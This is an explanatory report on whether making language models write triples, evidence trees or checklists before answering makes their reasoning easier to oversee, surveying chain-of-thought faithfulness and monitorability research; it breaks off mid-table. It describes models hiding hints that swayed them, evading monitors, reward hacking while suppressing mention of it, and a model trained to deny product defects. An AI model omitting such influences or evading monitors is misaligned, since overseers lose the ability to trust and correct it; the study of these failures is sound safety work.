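# Making language models write down entities, relations and evidence before they answer: does it make their reasoning easier to oversee?

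## What does it mean to make a model write down a structure before it answers?

Structured intermediate reasoning means making a large language model write a record in a fixed form, such as a list of facts, a checklist or a graph of evidence, before it answers. Developers do this partly to get better answers and partly for oversight. They hope that a person or another program can read the record, spot a mistake and correct it. How useful the record is for oversight depends on how the model produced it and whether it influenced the answer.

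### How a model writes, and why the order matters

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written.

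In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives. Each example showed the steps as well as the answer. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried. Such a series of written steps is called a chain-of-thought, and it is *free* chain-of-thought when the model writes ordinary prose with no required form.

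Wei and colleagues ran two control experiments on LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B that are relevant to written structures. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning, so the steps have to come first to help. When it wrote only an equation before the answer, GSM8K scores barely changed, although the equation did help on problems of one or two steps. They concluded that the GSM8K questions were too difficult to translate straight into an equation. An equation is a kind of structure, so this was an early sign that a bare structure can leave out intermediate reasoning that the model would otherwise write in prose.

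In 2022, a model wrote a chain-of-thought when the user asked for one. Reasoning models learn in training to write a long one before every answer, often between special markers that separate the two, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes.

An overseer wants to see this text because an answer alone gives no grounds for trusting the next one. A model may be right by luck, or may have reached a harmless-looking output through a plan nobody would approve. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) add an argument based on how the models work. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. To bring a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, it must write the result as a token and read it again. A long enough series of dependent steps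 therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The argument covers only hard tasks, and Korbak and colleagues say that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

They propose that a monitor read the chain of thought. A monitor is a person or model that checks another model's reasoning and actions for errors or misconduct. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the chain did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. But free prose is hard for monitors to use. It has no fixed parts, and much of it may be repetition or style, so a reader can't easily tell which sentences the answer depends on. A structure is meant to fix this by giving every entry a definite meaning.

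### Two routes to the answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four symbols. X is the input, usually a question and some documents. M is the intermediate structure that the model writes, and Y is the model's answer. C is a decision rule, a fixed procedure that computes C(M), the answer implied by the structure. If M is a marked checklist for a chemistry exam, for instance, C adds up the points.

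A model that writes M and then Y draws both from one distribution, which splits into two steps:

p(M, Y | X) = p(M | X) × p(Y | X, M)

The first factor is the writing of the structure and the second is the writing of the answer. The X in the second factor is where the trouble comes from. When the model writes Y it can still see the whole input, and it also has whatever it remembers from training. That leaves two routes:

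```
through the structure:   X  →  M  →  Y
around the structure:    X (or memory)  →  Y
```

Taking the lower route is called bypass. A model can write a perfect M and still bypass it completely, and its output will look the same as if it had used M.

### An invented film

Suppose the input is this passage, about a film that does not exist:

> *The Lantern Weir* (1974) was the first film Marta Oskeling directed. She shot it in Portugal with a Portuguese cast. Oskeling was born in Velsund and studied in Lisbon. Velsund is a harbour town in Norway.

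The question is "In which country was its director born?" The prompt asks for triples before the answer. A triple is one fact written as subject, relation, object; a prompt in *KiRAG* (2025), for example, tells the model to act as a "knowledge graph constructor" and list facts in that form. The model writes:

```
1. (The Lantern Weir, directed by, Marta Oskeling)
2. (Marta Oskeling, born in, Velsund)
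3. (Velsund, located in, Norway)
```

The decision rule C starts at the film, follows "directed by" to a person, "born in" to a town and "located in" to a country, and returns the country. If any step has no matching triple, C returns nothing. Here C(M) is Norway, which is also the model's answer.

Researchers can test where the model's answer comes from by changing triple 3 to (Velsund, located in, Iceland), leaving the passage alone, and asking the model to answer again from the edited structure. They call this edit an intervention. C now returns Iceland, and so should a model that works from its triples, even though the passage still has Norway. If the model repeats "Norway", it has not taken its answer from the structure. Iceland is the wrong answer about Oskeling, but a false triple works as well as a true one for this test.

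The results of other edits are harder to interpret. If we change triple 2 to (Marta Oskeling, born in, Bergen), C returns nothing, since no triple gives Bergen's location. A model that still answers "Norway" may have ignored the edit, or may have used it and recalled Bergen's country from memory. Because these two cases look the same from outside, Somov and colleagues restricted their experiments to tasks where C gives every edited structure exactly one right answer.

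The passage also contains shortcuts. It mentions Portugal twice, which makes Portugal an easy wrong answer, and it names only one other country, so a model could answer Norway without working out who the director was. Real questions of this kind have the same weakness, and a model may also have seen the answer in training. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) uses the question of where the director of *Rough Going*, a silent western of 1925, was born. One passage names Wally Van as the director, another gives his birthplace as New Hyde Park, New York, and the rest are distractors. A model trained on Van's biography might need neither passage.

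*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives a sense of how common such shortcuts are. Its dataset asks for the answer together with the path of triples that leads to it. Ho and colleagues tried to make the path necessary by requiring that, for questions like the film one, the paragraph about the first entity not contain the answer. They then took a single-hop model, which is not designed to join facts across paragraphs, and trained it on part of the data and tested it on the rest, in rotation. It solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions. They used the unsolved questions for the test sets and the harder part of the training data.

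### Where the idea came from

Researchers were training models to give a proof along with an answer before chain-of-thought prompting existed. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PRover*, trained a model to read facts and rules in plain English, judge a statement true or false, and produce a proof as a graph linking the facts and rules involved. One part of the model gave the answer while other parts chose the pieces of the graph, so the answer did not have to depend on the proof. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) objected to this in *ProofWriter*. One version of their system derives a single conclusion, adds it to the known facts and repeats, so the finished proof records the steps the system took. On questions that need five steps, PRover and ProofWriter both answered 99.3% correctly, but PRover's proof matched a reference proof only 65.1% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a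 version of ProofWriter that writes the answer and proof together. The step-by-step version scored almost the same as that version. Chain-of-thought prompting then removed the need for special training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists among its forerunners the "scratchpad" of 2021 and several systems that reasoned in formal languages. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*, combined structured evidence with chain-of-thought prompting by using examples that show evidence triples, then an explanation in prose, then the answer. Somov and colleagues study current versions of this approach, called schema-guided reasoning, in which the model fills in a rubric, a checklist or a query and then decides.

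### Four things an overseer may want

People who call a structure "transparent" can mean quite different things by it. The film example separates four of them.

An overseer may want the structure to be true to the source, meaning that the passage supports every triple. The overseer can check this using only the passage and the triples. Some prompts try to enforce it. For example, a prompt in *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) gives the model a chain of triples with blanks and requires it to fill them with exact words from the documents. This rules out invented names, but the model could still write (Marta Oskeling, born in, Lisbon), which is false even though both names appear in the passage.

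Or the overseer may want the answer to follow from the structure, meaning that Y equals C(M). Three correct triples followed by the answer "Portugal" fail this test, and a program that runs C will detect the failure without the passage.

Faithfulness, the degree to which the answer depends on the reasoning shown, is much harder to establish. Three correct triples followed by "Norway" pass both of the checks above, but the model may have taken "Norway" from the passage's last sentence instead. Testing for faithfulness requires editing the triples and checking whether the answer changes to match. Somov and colleagues did this with 12 models and found that answers often agreed with the original structure but failed to follow it once it was edited.

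The literature uses the word "faithful" in several senses, which causes confusion. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers who study summaries and translations call a text faithful when it matches its source, while those who study explanations mean that it matches the model's actual reasoning. Wang and colleagues use the word in a third sense. Half of their reliability score depends on whether the triples agree with a stored knowledge base, and the other half on "faithfulness", which they measure as how close the written explanation is in meaning to the question, triples and answer combined. The faithfulness score only compares pieces of text, so a structure composed afterwards to fit an answer already chosen could do very well on it.

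Finally, the overseer may want a monitor to be able to find faults. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and stresses that it depends on the monitor as well as the model. A monitor can easily check three triples against a four-sentence passage. With three thousand triples and relations like "associated with", it could miss the one that matters, even if every triple is true and the model uses them all. A monitor can also spot a misreading of the passage in a structure that the model ignored when answering.

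### Three arrangements

Which of these an overseer can hope for depends a good deal on how the system puts M and Y together.

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes the structure and then the answer in the same output, as in Wang and colleagues' prompt. Lyu and colleagues call this general pattern "all-at-once" prompting and note that nothing in it forces the answer to depend on what precedes it. The lower route in the diagram therefore remains possible. Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that the validity of the reasoning in their prompt's examples was not strongly connected to the model's performance. This suggests that the model may learn the layout from the examples more than it learns to rely on evidence.

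Alternatively, the model can reason freely first and write the structure afterwards. Bare equations did poorly in 2022, which is a reason to let the model think in prose first. But the prose may already contain the word "Norway" before the model writes the triples, and the triples may then only record a conclusion it has already reached. If a reasoning model's chain is hidden, the overseer may see only the triples. Somov and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models they tested, so their results do not cover this case.

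In the remaining arrangement, a program, rather than the model, computes the answer from the structure. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a story mentions Gabrielle, her daughter Dorothy and Dorothy's son Vincent, and asks how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes down the two family relations. A small inference engine then applies a stored rule, that a daughter's son is a grandson, to produce the answer. Y equals C(M) by construction, so editing M changes the answer whenever it changes C(M). Systems can combine this with free reasoning. The prompt in *Once Upon an Input* (2025) has the model plan at length, extract the relevant items from the question, and write a program that calculates the answer from them.

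The program guarantees only that the answer follows from the structure the model wrote. *Logic-LM* (2023), which hands logic puzzles to a symbolic solver, promises faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *SymbolLKG* (2026) goes further and claims a level of interpretability and trust that chain-of-thought prompting cannot reach. Its safeguard is a loop that returns error messages to the model until the code runs, but code that misstates the problem can run without any error. If the model wrongly writes (Velsund, located in, Iceland), a solver will return Iceland every time. Lyu and colleagues are more careful and do not claim that the translation from question to structure is itself interpretable. A model could work out "Norway" without showing its reasoning, then write whatever triples lead to that answer, and the program would execute them faithfully.

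## How far can free chain-of-thought be trusted as a record of reasoning?

If a model can write triples to suit an answer it already has, it can do the same in prose. But reasoning models write prose anyway, so a structure is worth adding only if it gives an overseer something the prose doesn't. Since 2023, researchers have used two main tests to find out how much an overseer can learn from the prose. In the hint test, they plant a cue in the question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning short and check whether the answer changes.

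### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In its current form, the tester asks a question without a cue, notes the answer, then asks again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a complete record of the reasoning would mention it. For the question about *The Lantern Weir*, the cue could be a remark that a professor of film thinks the answer is Portugal. If the model then switches from Norway to Portugal and writes only about the Portuguese cast, it has left out what changed its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that cues like this shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

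Their models predate reasoning models. When Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had swayed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and six times with different kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint gave a professor's opinion, another claimed that the model had chosen the suggested answer in an earlier conversation, and another offered an answer key that someone had supposedly obtained without permission. In 10,276 runs, the hint led the model to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs.

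The models behind that average ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint also mattered, with models acknowledging the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. This pattern is better than the reverse for an overseer worried about misconduct, since models tend to acknowledge the hints that look like cheating.

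The ranking of models and hints is probably more informative than the percentages themselves, which depend partly on the scoring method. Young also scored the same runs with a looser method, which passed any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge did not count almost half of them as relying on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

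*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a critical review, repeats Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but it also describes a case that is hard to dismiss. A prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. When researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found that the model had started from 4 and chosen 0.8 to reach it.

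### Influences that nobody points out

Most of what sways a model in practice will be less explicit than Young's hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) planted irrelevant details, such as a passing remark that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. They presented each detail either as a casual aside or as an instruction to act on it and hide having done so. In the multiple-choice task, the detail was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to the example questions.

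They tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and was told exactly which detail to look for, information that real monitors rarely have. The table gives the share of shifted answers or ratings in which the monitor detected the influence.

| Task | Instruction to use the detail and hide it | Casual aside | Casual aside plus a prompt meant to reduce bias |
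|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | not tested |
| Writing code with a free choice of library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models told to hide a detail often wrote about that instruction. Without the instruction, the detail still influenced their choices, but they often never mentioned it. Most earlier tests of monitoring used prompts that told the model to conceal something or gave it a reason to, so their results may overstate how well monitoring works in ordinary use.

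Developers should worry most about the last column, where the prompts are ordinary good-faith instructions, such as to judge an essay on its argument, structure and clarity and ignore everything else. In the two-option task, telling the model to focus on practical factors barely reduced how often the detail changed its choice, but the model almost stopped mentioning that reason in its text. A checklist steers a model in much the same way, so a required structure could also have this side effect.

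The comparison is limited because Anthropic's interface returned only a summary of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. The comparison also relied on a single kind of monitor, although that monitor agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 120 sampled cases, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland checked three of the tasks with other judges and prompts.

### Cutting the reasoning short

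In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the model's reasoning and left the question unchanged. In the truncation test, they stopped the reasoning partway and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after twenty, the other eighteen did not produce it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes truncation as a test of whether the model needs its reasoning at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and paraphrased steps.

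This is like editing a triple and asking again, except that the edit is made to prose and there is no decision rule C. After deleting half a paragraph, the tester can see whether the answer changed but usually has no single right answer to compare it with.

Lanham and colleagues found that models relied on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), they also found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models. A likely explanation is that a larger model can solve more of the test questions before it writes anything, so its answers to those questions don't depend on the text.

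Newer versions of the test look at individual passages. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses Du and colleagues' method to measure how common consequential passages are. The researchers had the model continue from longer and longer openings of its own chain and tracked how the probability of its final answer changed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 41.9% of gpt-oss-120b's chains contained at least one passage that clearly shifted that probability by more than ten percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b on everyday ethical judgments, the figure was 15%.

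In the remaining chains, no single passage made a clear difference of that size. The reasoning may still be correct, and many small shifts can add up. But in most of gpt-oss-20b's moral arguments, an auditor reading line by line won't find one step that visibly decided the verdict.

### Do hard tasks force the reasoning into the open?

These tests may understate how well free chain-of-thought records reasoning, because following a hint or choosing between two airlines takes very little thought. Korbak and colleagues' argument that the text serves as working memory applies only to harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues found support for that argument in 2025. When a model could use a hint only by doing several steps of arithmetic, its written reasoning revealed the hint every time the hint influenced its answer.

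Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried the same idea on their own task and got a weaker result. They broke the fact about the airline into a chain of links and scattered them through the prompt. For example, one company runs the airline, another handles its ground services, and so on to a company that paid a fine for withholding overtime. They also checked that models could connect an airline to its fact when allowed to reason and mostly failed when not. On the details they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5 but barely changed for Grok 3 Mini. These results partly support the argument, but the monitor still missed about half of the shifts even though the models needed to write the steps down.

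The chains also had to be longer for stronger models. Six links were enough for most of the seven models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen before they had to reason in writing. The task difficulty needed to force reasoning into the text therefore depends on the model, and it rose sharply in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measures how well models reason without writing any steps by giving them mathematics problems to solve that way. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before got past about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which Astra succeeds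 half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability partly to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The lower a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, the more it can do without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Some changes in architecture also increase what a model can do without written steps. draganover notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A looped model can carry out more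 dependent steps between written tokens, which directly weakens the premise of Korbak and colleagues' argument.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's own document on GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak that asked developers to report this. Still, 40 minutes of competition mathematics is a small part of what models now do. A coding agent that works for the equivalent of a day presumably still has to write a great deal down, but a plan to misbehave may be much shorter than the task around it, so the agent may not need to write the plan down.

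Even when a hard task forces a model to write out reasoning, the model can leave some of it out. In March 2026 OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control the content of their chains of thought. Its November study found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase this control. In the UK institute's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content on request, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens without a request. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers pushed it to, but saw no sign of reasoning hidden in code. In the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the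 properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### What training does to the record

A developer who finds something alarming in a model's reasoning may want to train it away. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google estimated what happens when training puts pressure directly on the written reasoning by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The analysis covered reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task.

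According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader was not shown the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. Even at the end of the run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks.

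OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but this seems to have done less damage. The company's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would degrade the record. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The amount of pressure probably matters, and neither company has shown how much is safe.

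Anwar and colleagues tried to train in the opposite direction, towards reasoning that tells a reader more, without using a monitor whose blind spots the model could learn. For one prompt x, the model produces n pairs of a chain z and an output y. The reward for pair i is

```
r_i = (1 / length of y_i) × [ log p(y_i | x, z_i) − log( average over k of p(y_i | x, z_k) ) ]
```

The first term measures how likely the output is after its own chain, and the second how likely it is on average after all n chains. If every chain for the film question leads to "Norway" with certainty, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero for every chain. If half lead to "Norway" and half to "Portugal", each output is twice as likely after its own chain as on average, and the reward for every chain is log 2 divided by the output's length. Averaged over many samples, the bracketed quantity estimates the mutual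 information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning helps predict the output beyond what the prompt already does. The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

They tested this on models whose reasoning they had deliberately corrupted. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of its hacks before the new training and 37.4% after, with false alarms on 3.9% of the other solutions. The hacking rate also fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. Without the penalty on private meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other solutions. In a customer-service test, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to deny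 product defects did so less often after training, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The method also helped with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had not been corrupted. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting that model's unsafe replies rose from 60.5% to 70.2%.

One of the three methods in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) directly rewards the model according to a monitor's judgments. Scores generally improved, although the size of the gain depended on the model and the monitor. Anwar and colleagues avoid that dependence, but their reward can favour a chain that says "I will answer Portugal" and then invents a justification, because such a chain is highly informative about the output. Training can therefore make behaviour easier to predict from the text (monitorability) without making the text the real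 reason for it (faithfulness). Anwar and colleagues say they aim for useful signal, not a complete account, and they have yet to show that the gains carry over to failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

### What prose catches and what it misses

With free prose, the overseer doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, an advantage that no planted cue can measure. Anwar and colleagues call this monitoring for "unknown unknowns". Nobody can collect labelled examples of misconduct that nobody has thought of, but a model planning it may write about it anyway, whereas a fixed form has room only for what its designer expected. OpenAI found in 2025 that monitorability improved as models reasoned at greater length.

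Young searched models' reasoning and final answers separately for words connected with the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress acknowledgment of the hints, though a short answer may simply not discuss how the model got there. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only the final output misses most of these mentions. A structure written for users is part of that output, so replacing the raw reasoning with a set of triples could leave an overseer worse off.

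Prose reasoning is hard to check line by line. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that models sometimes make a mistake in the text, correct it internally and reach the right answer without writing down the correction. An auditor therefore can't infer from an error in the text that the answer is wrong, or from the absence of errors that the written steps produced the answer. Auditors have a fairly good chance of catching a model that is acting on an instruction to deceive, but a much worse chance with, for example, a model that marks down an airline because of a stray remark and then writes two sensible paragraphs about ticket prices.

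## What kinds of structure can a model build from a text, and how?

A model can write several kinds of structure from a text, including triples, evidence trees and checklists, and an auditor who finds prose hard to check may do better with one of these. Evidence trees record which statements support which, and checklists record answers to questions that a designer chose in advance. The model writes all of these itself, whereas a stored knowledge graph exists before anyone asks the question.

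### From a passage to triples

ERA-CoT, a prompting method from 2024, gets from a passage to an answer in five steps. For *The Lantern Weir*, they would go roughly like this:

1. List the entities: The Lantern Weir, Marta Oskeling, Portugal, Velsund, Lisbon and Norway.
2. Write down the relations that the text gives outright, such as (Marta Oskeling, born in, Velsund) and (Velsund, located in, Norway).
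3. Infer relations that the text only implies, such as (Marta Oskeling, born in, Norway) or, less safely, (Marta Oskeling, nationality, Portuguese).
4. Score the inferred relations and discard the weak ones, which should remove the Portuguese nationality.
5. Answer the question with the remaining relations in the prompt.

An auditor can check a relation from step 2 by finding the sentence it came from. Step 3 is harder to audit, and in this example it already contains the answer. The passage has no sentence about Oskeling being born in Norway, and the triple doesn't record which other triples the model combined to infer it.

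In Chain-of-Knowledge prompting, a language model writes triples before its explanation and answer. To make the worked examples for the prompt, Wang and colleagues had a model explain its answers to a few sample questions, retrieved candidate triples from a knowledge base, and asked five annotators to write the final ones. Many of the test questions come without a passage, so the model writes its triples from memory. One question is whether the sentence "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is plausible. Reasoning in prose, the model decided that White, a basketball player, probably played hockey. A triple isolates a mistake like this, so a program can look it up. The program first searches knowledge bases for the triple. If it finds nothing, a model trained on such data estimates how plausible the triple is. When the whole response scores too low, the program adds correct triples to the prompt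 and the language model tries again.

The gains were small on six tests of commonsense and factual knowledge, where gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points higher with triples than with ordinary chain-of-thought, and the checking added another 0.7 to 1.5 points. On a puzzle about the last letters of words, its score fell from 73.0% to 63.1%. Accuracy dropped only slightly when Wang and colleagues replaced every triple in the worked examples with a random one, which also suggests that the model learns mainly the layout from the examples.

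More recent systems build a graph from many documents at once. In *Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation*, Parekh, Jiang and Han (2025) had GPT-4o extract triples of the form (cause, relation, effect) from a set of documents. Their program merges entities with similar meanings, finds those that match the question, and follows the links forwards from causes or backwards from effects. It ranks the chains by similarity in meaning to the question and attaches the snippets of text that the triples came from, so an auditor can trace any link back to its source. Parekh and colleagues call this full traceability, but the answering model also receives the original text and can take its answer from either the text or the chains.

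Their graphs also appear to be fragmented. From 20 papers on Gaucher disease, a rare genetic disorder, GPT-4o extracted 4,501 entities but only 2,832 triples. Each triple links two entities, so connecting all 4,501 would take at least 4,500 triples. If these counts describe the finished graph, it has at least 1,669 separate pieces, and no chain can connect entities in different pieces.

A model can also check triples one at a time, and *GraphMERT* (2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the model reads a triple with the short passage it came from and judges whether the passage supports it. In the second, it judges whether the triple is a valid entry for a knowledge graph. The triple (Marta Oskeling, born in, Lisbon) should pass the validity check, because people are born in cities, but fail the check against the passage.

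### How often is the extraction right?

Researchers usually report extraction accuracy as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model found). F1 is high only when both are high. The rules for scoring relations can be strict. In *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (2026), a relation counts as correct only if its type and both of its entities match the experts' annotations.

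*LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) reports scores for seven models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on French-language material. The prompt contained only the task, the output format and the permitted types of entity and relation. Mistral-Small 3.2 had the highest F1 scores, 0.49 for strictly matched entities and 0.53 for relations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 and 0.07. Larger models with better prompts would presumably do much better, but many experiments on structured reasoning use models of this size or smaller. Nine of the 12 models that Somov and colleagues tested were in that group.

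Some systems first split the text into single statements, so that "Oskeling was born in Velsund and studied in Lisbon" becomes two sentences. According to *LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026), this helps models find more relations but makes them miss more entities. Small models did better when given both the original text and the split version.

*A Multi-granularity Interaction Network for Relational Triple Extraction* (2026) points out that when a system finds entities first and relations afterwards, a wrong entity does extra damage because the system pairs it with every other entity. If the model mistook "Lantern" for a separate entity in the film passage, it would have six false pairs to consider, one with each correct entity. *Beyond Tables* (2026), a benchmark whose models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, has a setting in which the model receives the correct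 entities, so any remaining mistakes must be in the relations.

How a bad triple affects the answer depends on whether a program or the model applies the decision rule C. If the model leaves out (Velsund, located in, Norway), a program that runs C returns nothing, and the auditor can see where the chain stops. A model that writes the answer itself will probably still write "Norway", because the passage is in its input, and someone who checks only the answers won't notice the missing triple.

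A wrong triple can do more harm. If the model misreads the passage and writes (Marta Oskeling, born in, Lisbon), it may then add (Lisbon, located in, Portugal), which is true, and C returns Portugal. The chain has no gaps, two of its three triples are true, and the wrong answer follows logically from the chain. To find the mistake, the auditor has to compare the middle triple with the passage.

True triples can also fail to connect. If the model writes "Marta Oskeling" in the first triple and "Oskeling" in the second, C finds no path from the film to the town. Merging similar entities, as Parekh and colleagues do, fixes this but may also merge two people with similar names. Longer chains are more likely to fail because they need more correct triples. A model that gets each triple right four times in five will get a chain of three right only about half the time, if its mistakes are independent.

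The prompt in *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* gives the model a draft chain of triples with some values marked "uncertain" and instructs it to replace every mark with words from the documents. The finished chain therefore no longer shows where the model was uncertain, information that would help an auditor.

### Evidence trees

An evidence tree records where each conclusion came from, which a bare triple does not. Its leaves are sentences from the source. Each step combines some of these into a new statement, and the last step reaches the root of the tree, called the hypothesis. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 such trees for school science questions. In their notation, with the four sentences of the film passage numbered in order, a tree for the film question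 looks like this:

```
sent1 & sent3 -> int1: The director of The Lantern Weir was born in Velsund
int1 & sent4  -> hypot: The director of The Lantern Weir was born in Norway
```

An auditor can take one line, look up its inputs and judge whether the conclusion follows. Sentence 2, which mentions Portugal and the Portuguese cast, doesn't appear in the tree, so the written argument doesn't use it.

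In EntailmentBank, the model is given a hypothesis that combines the question with the correct answer. The task therefore measures how well a model can justify an answer it already has, not how it finds one.

Dalvi and colleagues score each tree against one that trained annotators wrote. The leaves score measures whether the model picked the right source sentences, the steps score measures whether each step has exactly the right inputs, and the intermediates score measures whether the new sentences are close enough in meaning to the annotators'. A tree counts as perfect only if all three are correct. The table gives some results for T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model they trained on the collection.

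| What the model received | F1 for leaves | F1 for steps | Perfect trees |
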